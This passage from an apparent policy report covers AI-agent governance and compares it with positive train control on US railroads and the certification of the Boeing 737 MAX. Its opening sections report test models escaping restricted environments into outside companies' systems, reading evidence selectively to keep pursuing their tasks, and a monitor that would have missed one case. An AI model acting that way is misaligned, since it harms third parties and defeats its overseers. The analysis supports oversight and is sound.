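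The first search missed a fourth incident. In September, Anthropic disclosed that an early version of one of its models had entered outside systems in January. Staff had found the incident in August, about seven months after it happened, while gathering records for METR's independent investigation. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records. Automatic checks passed 9.2 million of them (about 2%) to an AI model for closer review. The search found no further cases of similar severity.

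### Who was responsible for the boundary

OpenAI ran its test in an environment it controlled, with restricted network access. However the agents got past the restrictions, no other company had promised OpenAI that the restrictions would hold. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that its public products use, to measure the models' full ability. It was both developer and deployer, so it had no one to share the duty with.

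An outside partner, Irregular, had built the environments for Anthropic's tests. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Anthropic traced this to a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither checked the connection adequately before the tests or watched the logs closely enough during them. The invoice example suggested this kind of failure at an interface, but here the loss fell on companies outside the arrangement.

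Anthropic said it was approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. That seems the right rule for dealing with outside companies, whatever the contract between the two firms says. Anthropic chose to test its models without their usual safeguards, and it could read the transcripts. A company whose systems an agent enters by accident cannot find out which of the two firms configured the network.

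The models' judgement failed as well as the network boundary. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It withdrew much of that assessment in September, after finding that the models had interpreted evidence selectively and pursued their tasks recklessly. Researchers reran the PyPI case from several points and changed the evidence the model saw. Clearer evidence that the environment was real had little effect on the model's actions, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

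Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the incidents, and its new live monitors reliably did. But a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the PyPI case, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was a simulation. The reviewing agent in the lending example had the same weakness when it relied on the lender's incorrect income record.

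Cutting off internet access would have prevented all four incidents, but that isn't always an option. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which the model had internet access by design and took unauthorised actions. That test relied on limits on what the model was permitted to do online, which are harder to enforce than a complete block on internet access.

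CNN reported Meta's case in August in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. The Indian Express reported Google's in September in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. Four developers have now been affected, so carelessness at a single firm is no longer enough to explain the incidents.

### The Information Commissioner's enquiries

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data-protection law, turned its attention to AI agents on October 8. It had contacted several developers after reports of agents getting round safeguards (Heaton, 2026, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*). Its director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).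 The ICO was applying existing law, and a company could not avoid it by arguing that nobody had told the agent to do what it did.

The ICO also asked companies for evidence by November 20 to help it prepare a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. One of the call's six themes was who counts as the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). Controllers must report breaches, so if a developer became the controller of customer records that its agent had copied from another firm, it would have to report the breach itself. The 30 detailed questions also cover agent identifiers and logs that reveal tampering (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*).

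The ICO could require both companies in such a case to explain themselves, so it is better placed than most regulators to see the whole chain. But its powers depend on personal data being involved, so it would have little to investigate if an agent took only source code or test answers.

### Three bills in Congress

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major bills on frontier AI, but none had become law. According to the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

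The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Its sponsors introduced the first version in the week of OpenAI's announcement. One sponsor, Rep. Houchin, said in a press release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office that such incidents should not "stay behind closed doors." That version placed its duties on the company that trained the model, according to a summary from Trahan's office (2026). It would also have let members of the public report incidents confidentially, so Hugging Face could have used the channel too. In August, Rep. Suhas Subramanyam sought to add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). Trahan published a summary of a revised bill in November.

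The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. That could prevent harm from public products, but not accidents in testing, which happen before approval is required. One of the models that entered Hugging Face's systems was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would go further by having government evaluators inside AI companies test models before internal as well as external use. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This liability provision is the only one in the comparison by Hashim and colleagues that clearly makes one company answerable to another. Under it, Hugging Face could bring a claim against OpenAI, and a company that Anthropic's models entered might be able to bring one without first working out what Irregular had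 done.

However, liability helps only those who know they have a claim. The companies in Anthropic's cases learned of the intrusions from Anthropic. A developer that expects to pay for whatever it finds has a reason not to look, so the liability rule would work better alongside a duty to search and notify. The comparison includes no duty to warn a company that an agent has entered its systems.

Most of SAFE AI's measures would also not take effect until 18 months after the bill passed. Even if Congress passed it in December 2026, they would begin in June 2028, about 29 months after the earliest of Anthropic's incidents. The White House's SI Force, a task force on advanced AI, has moved faster, giving frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. An auditor who read test records could find incidents like Anthropic's, but would see only the developer's records of them.

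### An ordinary failure or a missing overseer

There is a good case that these were ordinary security failures. A company ran a dangerous test, did not contain it and damaged someone else's property. The fixes Anthropic listed, such as checking every route to the internet and watching logs in real time, are familiar security practice. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. If he is right, a criminal case would be difficult, because computer intrusion laws usually depend on what a person knew or intended. A negligence claim, however, does not require malice. On this view, existing law already identifies who is responsible, as Bennett Moses would expect.

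The case for a governance gap depends on detection. No authority had both OpenAI's and Hugging Face's records during the intrusion, and in Anthropic's cases a negligence claim was no use to companies that did not know they were victims. Criminal intrusions also often go unnoticed for months, but in these incidents law-abiding companies held the best evidence, full transcripts of the agents' work, and could have read it at any time.

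Assigning responsibility for such incidents therefore needs little new law. Detecting them does require something new, though perhaps less than an overseer of every agent chain. Anthropic began looking almost as soon as OpenAI's case showed what to look for, and it found its first three incidents within two days, which suggests that lack of knowledge was part of the problem. The larger part was probably that most of the harm from leaving a test network's connection open fell on outsiders, so the companies running the tests had less reason to check it, even though checking is easy and well understood.

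Lawmakers could borrow the 72-hour rule from data-protection law and require developers to notify any company their agents enter within 72 hours of discovering the intrusion. Anthropic came close to that standard without being asked, sending notices about three days after it found the first incidents. But because the deadline starts at discovery, it would not have shortened the seven months it took to find the January incident. To shorten that delay, a rule would have to require developers to review their test records on a fixed schedule.

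## Train control on US railroads: a safety system added to a running network

US railroads provide a well-documented test of whether a legal deadline can make firms do safety work they would otherwise put off. In October 2008, Congress gave the railroads until the end of 2015 to install positive train control (PTC), a system that brakes a train automatically when the crew fails to. Federal accident investigators had been asking for something like it since 1970. The railroads finished in December 2020, five years after the original deadline.

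### How the system stops a train

PTC must prevent collisions between trains, derailments caused by speeding, trains entering a stretch of track where people are working, and trains running through a switch in the wrong position. (A switch is the movable section of rail that sends a train onto one track or another.) In a PTC system, the railroad's control office, or back office, keeps a database of the track and sends each train its speed limits and its permission to run as far as a given point. Units beside the track report the signals and the positions of the switches. A computer on the locomotive receives this information by radio and compares it with the train's own position and speed.

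GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2013), a report by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, explains the version that most freight lines use. The locomotive's computer finds its position by satellite and continually recalculates how much distance the train needs to stop. In the simplest case, a train moving at v metres per second, with brakes that slow it by a metres per second every second, needs a distance of

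d = v² / 2a.

A freight train travelling at 80 km/h (about 22 metres per second) that slows by 0.2 metres per second every second needs about 1.2 km to stop. At twice the speed, it would need four times the distance. The computer warns the crew as the train nears its stopping distance from a red signal, and applies the brakes if they don't respond. Before PTC, a dispatcher on most lines could turn a signal red, but only the crew could stop the train.

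The system fails if any of the three parts loses contact. On December 5, 2025, two Florida railroads lost their back-office servers, and the outage also affected a third railroad that ran on one of their tracks, according to the Federal Register notice *Brightline Trains Florida's and Florida East Coast Railway's Requests To Operate*.

Railroads commonly share track in this way. The railroad that owns a line is the host, and a railroad that runs trains on another's line is a tenant. A tenant's train without working equipment can still pass a red signal and hit a train that has it. According to the Federal Railroad Administration (2020), the national safety regulator, the law therefore requires the tenant's locomotives to communicate with and respond to the host's system, even while crossing from one company's track to another's. This is harder when hosts use different technology. The passenger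 railroad Amtrak locates trains on its line between Boston and Washington with devices fixed in the track, and it had to equip about 300 locomotives separately for the freight railroads' satellite-based system.

### Thirty-eight years of recommendations

Simpler devices that stop trains automatically date from the early 1920s. Railroads installed them on a significant part of the network under federal orders, but the regulator let railroads remove many of them after the Second World War as passenger traffic declined. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2010), the regulation implementing the 2008 law, recounts this history.

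In August 1969, two commuter trains collided near Darien, Connecticut, killing four people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates such accidents but has no power to order changes. In 1970 it asked the Federal Railroad Administration to study whether that agency could require automatic train control. In 1987 it recommended a binding requirement, and in 1990 it put the measure on its first list of most-wanted safety improvements. The NTSB (2021) counts 154 accidents it investigated that positive train control (PTC) could have prevented, from Darien in 1969 to Carey, Ohio, in 2019. Missing knowledge, one of the five causes of lag, therefore explains very little of the delay.

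Missing technology explains more of the early delay. Suitable microprocessors and digital radio arrived only in the mid-1980s. The freight railroads then wrote open specifications that would have let trains cross from one company's track to another's. They tested pilot versions fairly successfully but never deployed them widely because of the cost. The regulator put about $40 million into further prototypes. It also tried with the industry to design one standard system, but this did not prove viable. Reports in 1994, 1999 and 2004 all concluded that the safety benefits alone did not justify the expense.

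The regulator did act on one line. In 1998, as Amtrak prepared to run trains at up to 150 miles an hour, the regulator ordered every railroad operating between New Haven and Boston to equip its locomotives with train control. Amtrak installed the system between 2000 and 2002. Going from order to installation took only four years because the line was short and the danger from high speed was obvious.

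On September 12, 2008, a Metrolink commuter train passed a red signal in the Chatsworth district of Los Angeles and hit a Union Pacific freight train head-on, killing 25 people. The president signed the Rail Safety Improvement Act less than five weeks later. The bill, with a mandate for positive train control (PTC) in it, had been before Congress since May 2007, and both chambers had passed versions of it before the collision. Chatsworth probably made the bill harder to oppose. Senators also cited a 2005 accident in Graniteville, South Carolina, where a wrongly set switch sent a freight train into a parked one. About 60 tons of chlorine gas escaped and nine people died.

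### Costs twenty times the benefits

The regulator published its own estimate with the 2010 regulation. The discount rate in the table sets how much less a future dollar counts than a present one.

| Over 20 years | 3% discount rate | 7% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment and office systems | $4.80 billion | $4.07 billion |
| Maintenance | $8.41 billion | $5.48 billion |
| **Total cost** | **$13.21 billion** | **$9.55 billion** |
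| Deaths and injuries avoided | $0.47 billion | $0.31 billion |
| Property damage, delays and other losses avoided | $0.20 billion | $0.13 billion |
| **Total safety benefit** | **$0.67 billion** | **$0.44 billion** |

The costs are 20 to 22 times the benefits. The regulator valued each life saved at $6 million. For the benefits to equal the costs at the 3% discount rate, it would have had to value each life at about $165 million and raise the value of injuries in proportion.

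The NTSB's accident record provides a separate check. KSL's *Toll of railroads' speed control lag* reports that by December 2017, the accidents the NTSB considered preventable had caused 298 deaths, 6,763 injuries and nearly $385 million in property damage. At $6 million each, the deaths come to about $1.8 billion. The regulator estimated that preventing injuries was worth 76 cents for every dollar from preventing deaths, which would add $1.4 billion. With the property damage, the total is about $3.5 billion over 48 years, compared with a cost of $9.5 billion or more over 20 years. The NTSB counted only accidents it had investigated, so the true harm was greater, but even twice the total would be less than the cost. The 154 accidents on the list average about three a year nationwide. PTC also does not prevent collisions at road crossings or deaths of trespassers, which account for 95% of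 rail deaths.

One objection is that averages give too little weight to a rare disaster. A chlorine leak like Graniteville's could kill far more people in a large city. GAO noted that the regulator had tested the uncertainty in its cost estimates but not in its benefit estimates. Still, to close the gap between costs and benefits by saving lives alone, PTC would have to prevent at least 2,000 more deaths over the 20 years. The case therefore depends on how likely a catastrophe on that scale was, which nobody seems to have estimated.

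Another objection is that the regulator left out commercial benefits such as lower fuel use and more punctual freight. A study for the Chlorine Institute, a trade group, estimated that this understated the benefits by more than $12 billion, roughly the whole gap, according to Progressive Railroading's *Chlorine Institute to FRA* (2010). In response, consultants for the railroads reported no substantial commercial benefits and warned that PTC could take money from other safety technology (Progressive Railroading, 2010). Both sides had money at stake. GAO's findings were closer to the railroads' view. One railroad told GAO that PTC data might save an extra 1 to 2% of fuel. The large freight railroads then spent about $3.5 billion a year on diesel for their main-line trains, so the same saving across all of them would be $35 million to $70 million a year, compared with a gap of more than $800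 million a year.

On these figures, the decision not to equip the whole network before 2008 was defensible, so a long lag is not always a failure. Congress might still have decided that passengers deserved the protection whatever it cost. But Jerry Ellig of the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, found no analysis of costs, benefits or alternatives in the congressional hearings and committee reports.

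The stronger criticism of the delay is that the regulator could have required train control on only some lines. In 1998 it had ordered train control on one dangerous line, and it could have extended the requirement to the busiest routes that commuter and freight trains shared and to those that carried chlorine past large towns. Benefits per mile would presumably have been higher there. The 2010 estimate can't settle this, because the regulator did not compare the full mandate with a smaller one.

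### Twelve years of installation

After the law passed, railroads could no longer refuse to pay, but the work still took twelve years. Much, but not all, of this later delay was therefore technical. The 2013 report and GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2015), the latter based on interviews with 29 railroads, describe five main obstacles.

| Obstacle | Technical part | Part that someone chose |
|---|---|---|
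| Technology not ready | PTC needed more than 20 components, and nobody had designed them to work together | Congress set the date before many of the components existed |
| Cost | About 18,000 locomotives and 38,000 trackside units needed work | Congress gave commuter railroads the duty without reliable funding |
| Radio spectrum | Radios of neighbouring railroads could interfere with each other | Federal officials told commuter railroads to buy frequencies from existing licence holders |
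| Suppliers | Few engineers understood both the software and railroad operations | A single deadline made about forty railroads compete for two or three suppliers of each main part |
| Interoperability | Systems from different makers had to exchange messages reliably | The regulator left hosts and tenants to settle who needed equipment, and when |

The big freight railroads' largest obstacle was the technology, and they did not name money as a problem. In 2013 they expected the final back-office software in 2014, but it was still in testing in September 2015. Meanwhile, laboratory tests of the locomotive software found two defects serious enough to halt trials on working trains. In 2013, BNSF, which had begun developing its system in 2003, was the only one of the four largest railroads that still expected to finish on time, and by 2015 none of the four did. BNSF's head start suggests that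 more investment before 2008 would have shortened the work, but not by enough to meet the deadline.

Smaller railroads had more trouble with money and suppliers. One expected to pay $32 million, as much as it spent on capital projects in ten years. Another could not get suppliers to return its calls until a large railroad intervened. Three of the four commuter railroads that expected to equip their own tracks and trains by 2015 had received state or federal funds, so public money seems to have made a difference. The government eventually provided about $3.4 billion in grants and loans.

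The clearest avoidable delay involved radio poles. In 2013, the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses radio use, learned that freight railroads had put up about 10,000 poles without its environmental and historical review. It asked them to stop building while it worked out a faster process, and railroads told GAO that they lost at least a year. The Federal Railroad Administration had not anticipated the problem. It was enforcing a deadline while the FCC held up work needed to meet it, and neither agency was considering the project as a whole.

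Interoperability was among the last things the railroads achieved. One large freight railroad had to decide which of its 260 tenants needed equipment. By May 2015 it had identified four that did, and it was still checking. The regulator declined to get involved in such decisions because it considered them commercial matters between private companies. By June 2019, PTC was running on 87% of the required route miles, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Next Steps for Positive Train Control Implementation* (2019). Yet the AASHTO Journal reported that summer that more than half of the railroads still described interoperability as a major or moderate challenge. The Long Island Rail Road achieved full interoperability with Amtrak only on December 5, 2020, according to its parent, the MTA.

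### What the deadline changed

With each recommendation, the NTSB had to persuade a regulator that did not believe the benefits justified the cost. The statute took that decision away from the regulator, which wrote in 2010 that the costs "would far exceed the benefits" but that the law gave it no latitude. Railroads had to submit installation plans by April 2010 and faced fines if they did not carry them out. Owners of MCP servers, many of whom still run old versions, have no such deadline.

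The deadline also helped with a problem that voluntary efforts had not solved. A railroad that equipped its trains alone gained little on other companies' tracks, and it risked choosing a system that nobody else would use. By the time Congress took up the bill, the four largest freight railroads had chosen technology from the same supplier, Wabtec. As the bill advanced, they worked with Wabtec to make their versions more compatible. Because the deadline applied to all of them, each had a reason to expect that the others would equip their trains too.

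The deadline was unrealistic, though. In September 2015, 20 of the 29 railroads in GAO's study expected to finish one to five years late. The regulator could fine a railroad $25,000 for wilfully failing to complete a section of track, but it could hardly shut down the national network. METRO Magazine (2015) reported that the railroads themselves had warned Congress they would probably have to stop traffic on major routes without an extension. In May 2015, an Amtrak train had derailed at high speed in Philadelphia, killing eight people, on a stretch of track where PTC was not yet operating.

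Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018 and allowed up to two more years for railroads that met certain conditions. GAO found that only four railroads had finished on their own tracks by the end of 2018. By September 30, 2020, PTC was not yet active on about 223 route miles, according to a Federal Railroad Administration progress report (2020). On December 29, the agency announced that PTC was operating on all 57,536 route miles. The conditional extension worked better than the original deadline, probably because most of the technology was ready by then and railroads had to show progress to get more time.

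Better supervision might have revealed the trouble earlier. The regulator relied largely on annual reports in which the railroads did not consistently explain what was delaying them. The regulator did not set up a task force to track each railroad until May 2015, seven months before the original deadline.

The rush also raised costs. To save time, some railroads took locomotives out of service twice, once to begin installing equipment and again when the software was ready. The regulator thought a longer schedule would have reduced costs, but not below its low estimate of $6.7 billion at the 7% rate, which is still about 15 times the benefits.

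The deadline required railroads to have the system running by a set date but did not specify what should happen when it stopped working. In 2024, the Federal Railroad Administration acknowledged that its rules did not adequately cover temporary outages, including outages for repairs and failures of a train's equipment to start properly. It proposed strict limits on running trains during these outages. When the Florida servers failed the following year, the two railroads had to ask the agency for permission to keep operating.

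## The Boeing 737 MAX: certifying a change to an old design

Boeing's 737 MAX entered service with an automatic function that could push the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. One manufacturer puts an airliner's design together, and a regulator must approve it before the aircraft can carry passengers. That should make an airliner easier to oversee as a whole than railroad train control, which had to fit equipment that many companies already owned and ran. Yet reviewers found that Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had examined the MAX's changes largely one at a time, as amendments to a design from 1967.

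### From hazards to requirements

Two guidelines from SAE International, an engineering standards body, describe the usual way to assess a whole aircraft. ARP4754 covers the development of the aircraft and its systems, and ARP4761 covers the accompanying safety assessments. Engineers list what the aircraft must do, such as climb, steer and brake, and work out what would happen if each function failed or operated at the wrong time. They give each failure condition a severity class, which determines how rare it must be. They then divide that requirement among the systems and parts, and check the finished design against it.

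The FAA's current guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines the classes. The limits in the table come from the accompanying FAA rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024).

| Class | Effect of the failure | Highest acceptable chance per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Significantly lower safety margins or a significantly higher workload for the crew | about 10⁻⁵ (1 in 100,000) |
| Hazardous | Much lower safety margins, a workload too heavy for the crew to cope with reliably, or a few serious or fatal injuries | about 10⁻⁷ (1 in 10 million) |
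| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ (1 in a billion) |

The trade magazine Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* explains the origin of the last figure. In the 1970s, airliners had about four accidents per million flight hours, and about a tenth of them involved aircraft systems, or four per 10 million hours. Regulators aimed for less than one per 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. They assumed that a large aircraft had about 100 failure conditions that could cause a disaster, which left 10⁻⁹ for each. As with the bank that set a limit for each stage of a loan application, the total risk depends on how many limits there are, and each new function may add failure conditions.

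Nobody can confirm a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour by flying. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each flew 3,000 hours a year would need more than 300 years to reach a billion hours. Engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of the parts, which they can measure, and the calculation depends heavily on whether the parts fail independently.

### Two sensors with a shared cause

Suppose that an aircraft has two sensors, each with a 10⁻⁵ chance of failing during a one-hour flight, and that a catastrophe happens only if both fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is

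10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰,

which is ten times better than the target. Now suppose that one event, such as icing or a mechanic's repeated mistake, can disable both sensors at once, and that its chance is 10⁻⁶. The chance of losing both becomes

10⁻⁶ + 10⁻¹⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁶.

That is about ten thousand times higher than before and a thousand times higher than the target, although the shared event causes only about a tenth of each sensor's failures. To meet the target, it would have to cause fewer than one in ten thousand of those failures. Adding a third sensor of the same kind would hardly help.

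The FAA therefore counts any set of failures as a single failure unless engineers can show they are independent. It also tells manufacturers to assume any single part may fail, however unlikely, and to make sure the result is not catastrophic. The agency dropped the explicit version of this rule for most systems by mistake in 1970, but manufacturers kept following it, and the agency restored it in 2024.

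### A function that outgrew its assessment

The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737, and they tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that brought the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but a high reading from either one was enough to activate MCAS.

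The FAA convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), with specialists from NASA and nine other aviation authorities, to study the certification of the flight controls. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) traces how MCAS changed. Boeing first designed it for high speeds and assessed that version. During flight tests, the company extended MCAS to low speeds because the aircraft's behaviour near a stall was unacceptable. Boeing did not update the system safety assessment because it still considered high speed the critical case. The software on the certified aircraft was two revisions later than the version assessed.

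Boeing's pilots tried the low-speed version of MCAS in a simulator, and the company concluded that the severity class should stay the same. According to NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing had classed unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as major. A sensor that failed once in 100,000 hours could meet the requirement for that class on its own, but it would fail ten thousand times too often for the catastrophic class. The catastrophic class would also have ruled out the design because it does not allow a single failure to cause the hazard.

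The lower class depended on the pilots. Boeing assumed, in line with FAA guidance, that a crew would recognise the problem and respond correctly within about four seconds. MCAS moved the stabilizer by 0.27 degrees per second, so in that time it would move

0.27 × 4 ≈ 1.1 degrees,

which a pilot could easily correct. JATR found no studies to support the timing. Part of it dated from the 1960s, when crews watched the autopilot constantly, and test pilots used it in trials where they knew which failure was coming. A NASA study had found that active airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event.

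The simulator tests were also too simple. Boeing moved the stabilizer as MCAS would but did not simulate the false sensor reading that might cause the movement. In the accidents, that reading also set off alerts about speed and altitude and a stick shaker, which vibrates the controls to warn of a stall. The pilots therefore faced several apparent problems at once.

On the Lion Air flight from Jakarta, one sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the other. MCAS first pushed the nose down for ten seconds, more than twice the assumed response time. It later did so more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few. All 189 people on board died. Boeing had concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one, because the pilots would restore the aircraft's balance each time. On the Ethiopian Airlines flight, which killed 157, the crew apparently cut power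 to the stabilizer, as the procedure required, but the aircraft was already badly out of balance. The power was evidently back on when MCAS last activated.

A different Lion Air crew had the same fault on the previous flight, but turned off power to the stabilizer and landed safely. They cut the power only after MCAS had moved the stabilizer several times, and they turned it back on once before leaving it off. The NTSB found that the crews' responses differed on all three flights and never matched Boeing's assumptions. A design that depends on every crew responding promptly and correctly has very little safety margin.

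Boeing had also analyzed combined failures across the aircraft, but for these sensors it studied only the worst case, in which one gave no reading and the other a false one. That case was already catastrophic, so Boeing did not revise the analysis when it added MCAS. Boeing therefore missed that a single false reading, which had been much less serious on the older aircraft, had become dangerous. European regulators had recommended that Boeing submit this analysis for certification, but it remained an internal document.

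### Approval as an amendment

The FAA approved the first 737 in 1967. In June 2012, Boeing applied to add the MAX to the existing certificate, and the agency approved the amendment in March 2017. Under the Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer must reassess the parts it changes and any parts those changes affect, but the rest of the aircraft can often stay under older standards.

The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as before, and nothing in the new design affected them, so they fell outside the review. The sensors were no more likely to fail than on the older 737, but MCAS depended on them, so a failure could now make MCAS move the tail. Members of the JATR team recommended extending the review to parts that affect a change as well as those affected by it.

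The team also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the rule, so stricter enforcement would not have solved this problem. The FAA's guidance on when a change requires a new certificate focused on large structural changes and did not count new software or a new role for the crew. There were no criteria for deciding when an old design could no longer support modern safety features.

Approval by amendment has advantages. Engineers often understand a part with decades of service better than its replacement, and fully reassessing every old part would take specialists away from the new ones. Boeing also argued that differences between the two models could confuse pilots who flew both. That argument was reasonable for experienced 737 crews, but the MAX was the first 737 model that some airlines, such as Air Canada, had bought, and the first officer on the Ethiopian flight had gone straight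 to the MAX.

Much of the paperwork revised documents for the previous 737, which scattered the description of MCAS across several files. Different groups at the FAA knew something about it, but the certification documents did not clearly explain its sensor inputs or the limits of its authority. Boeing also removed MCAS from the draft operating manual, so the FAA board that assessed pilot training didn't fully understand it. The JATR team believed that the agency's technical staff would probably have demanded a separate analysis of this new use of the stabilizer if they had known the details.

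### Delegating the checks to Boeing

US law lets the FAA authorise qualified private individuals to carry out inspections and approve designs on its behalf. At Boeing, about 1,500 people worked in the unit that did this. The FAA office that supervised them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, to oversee five families of aircraft. The FAA initially delegated approval of about 40% of the MAX's certification plans and later delegated more. At first it kept approval of the safety documents on MCAS, but it later delegated that too.

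The case for delegation rests on expertise and volume. Boeing's engineers know their systems in detail, and the certification of the MAX produced far more documents than 24 people could examine closely. To replace the delegated staff, the FAA would have to recruit hundreds of specialists, many of them from the companies it regulates. Most aviation authorities delegate some of this work. According to JATR, the FAA's certification process played a major part in airliners' excellent safety record. In roughly the decade before the review, only one passenger died in an accident on a US airline.

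The main criticism is that the people who do the checks depend on the company for their pay and careers. The review found signs of undue pressure on Boeing's delegated engineers, a problem the FAA had already identified in its own oversight interviews. Communication with the FAA was also difficult, because a delegated engineer with a question had to try to settle it inside Boeing first and had to submit a summary of any conversation with the agency.

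JATR concluded that extensive delegation does not make an aircraft unsafe if the regulator properly supervises the delegated work. The team believed that more FAA involvement with MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. This is plausible but hard to test. The agency's engineers might have overlooked the same scattered facts, and a larger staff would have helped only if they had known where to look.

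The choice of what to delegate therefore matters more than the percentage. Other authorities publish criteria for this choice, such as how critical or novel an item is. Boeing's engineers did not regard MCAS as novel, partly because a military tanker based on the 767 already used a version of it. The review team disagreed because the version on the MAX worked differently. MCAS received less attention because Boeing judged that it was familiar and that its failure would be no worse than "major".

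### What changed after the crashes

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots on unwanted stabilizer movement, but it let the MAX keep flying. It grounded the aircraft in the United States on March 13, 2019, three days after the Ethiopian crash, and lifted the ban in November 2020. The agency's review of the redesign, FAA (2021), lists MCAS's reliance on one sensor and its repeated commands as the first two safety issues. The new software compares both sensors and allows only one activation each time the angle of attack becomes too high. The repair took about 20 months after the grounding, far less than the twelve years railroads needed to install train control. Boeing and the airlines had a strong incentive to finish, because the MAX couldn't carry passengers until they did.

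In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which directly addressed the MCAS case. The law required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and gave the agency approval over the individuals who carry out delegated checks. The FAA can still delegate routine work, but before it delegates the safety review of a critical design feature, it must verify the manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour, including that of pilots.

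The FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (April 2024) extended to aircraft manufacturers a requirement for a formal process to find and control hazards. The 2019 review had suggested such a process as one way to make safety analysis independent of the design teams. At Boeing, those teams had assessed their own systems.

The FAA still delegates certification work to Boeing. It renewed the company's authority for three years from June 2025. In September 2025, it let Boeing resume issuing some airworthiness certificates for 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, a task the agency had taken back in 2019 and 2022 respectively. Such a certificate confirms, among other things, that one finished aircraft matches the approved design, but it would not reveal a flaw in that design.

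### A rule that took 22 years

The 2024 rule on system safety assessment was in preparation long before the MAX. An industry advisory committee sent the FAA its recommendations in a letter dated August 13, 2002 (ARAC, 2002). European regulators adopted the corresponding changes 14 months later, while the FAA took 22 years. Other working groups had made inconsistent proposals on hidden failures, so the FAA asked for a common set of criteria in 2006 and received it in 2010. It did not propose the rule until December 2022.

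Cost doesn't explain the delay well. The FAA found that the rule would cost manufacturers little or nothing extra, because they already had to meet the European version to sell their aircraft in Europe. Much of the industry was also following a 2002 draft of the new guidance, so industry practice lagged less than the official rules did. But manufacturers could still use the old guidance, and the FAA took almost five more years to act after JATR called that guidance "geriatric" and urged the agency to hurry.

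The new rule deals mainly with hidden failures, which give no sign until something else goes wrong. Suppose that a backup system fails without warning about once in 100,000 hours. If mechanics test it every 100 hours, the chance that it is already broken reaches

10⁻⁵ × 100 = 10⁻³

just before each test. When a hidden failure and one further failure could together destroy an aircraft, the rule limits the chance of the hidden one to 1 in 1,000 and that of the further one to about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. The combination must still meet the target of 10⁻⁹. If the hidden failure is at its limit, the other must therefore have a chance of no more than 10⁻⁶. Where practical, manufacturers must remove the combination altogether. After the crash of Lauda Air Flight 004, for example, the fix was to add a third lock to the thrust reversers, so that two failures would no longer be enough.

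Adopting the 2024 rule earlier would probably not have prevented the MAX accidents. Europe had adopted most of its changes in 2003, and the European regulator still accepted the aircraft. The ban on single failures applies only to conditions that someone has classed as catastrophic, and Boeing put MCAS in a lower class. The guidance issued with the rule is more relevant because it implements the 2020 law's instruction to make manufacturers document failure modes and pilots' response times.

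Lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle there either. A joint FAA-industry study warned in 2002 that the methods for predicting how people respond to failures needed improvement. In 2019, the NTSB believed that better methods probably existed, but they were still not a standard part of certification.

The 2024 rule will also affect old designs slowly. It applies to a changed aircraft only if the change is significant under the Changed Product Rule, or if the aircraft's certificate already includes the new standard. A manufacturer can therefore keep making smaller changes to an old design under the old standard.

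### Applying the method to agents

The first step of an aviation assessment would suit the furniture maker's payment chain. The firm could start with a failure of the whole chain, such as money going to the wrong account, and work back to each agent and tool. The next steps are harder to apply because they rely on a design that stays fixed between approvals and on parts with known failure rates.

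An aircraft manufacturer needs approval to change a certified design, but the owner of a remote tool can change the tool without telling the companies that use it. Medical regulators have a related problem with insulin pumps and sensors that patients can combine in different ways, though each part at least has a specification. Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, argues that language models don't fit aviation's software standard, DO-178C. For the most critical software, the standard requires developers to trace every piece of code to a requirement and every requirement to a test. A model's behaviour comes from training, so nobody can trace it this way, and the same input may give different outputs. Zietsman quotes an earlier European report on neural networks, which concluded that "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic."

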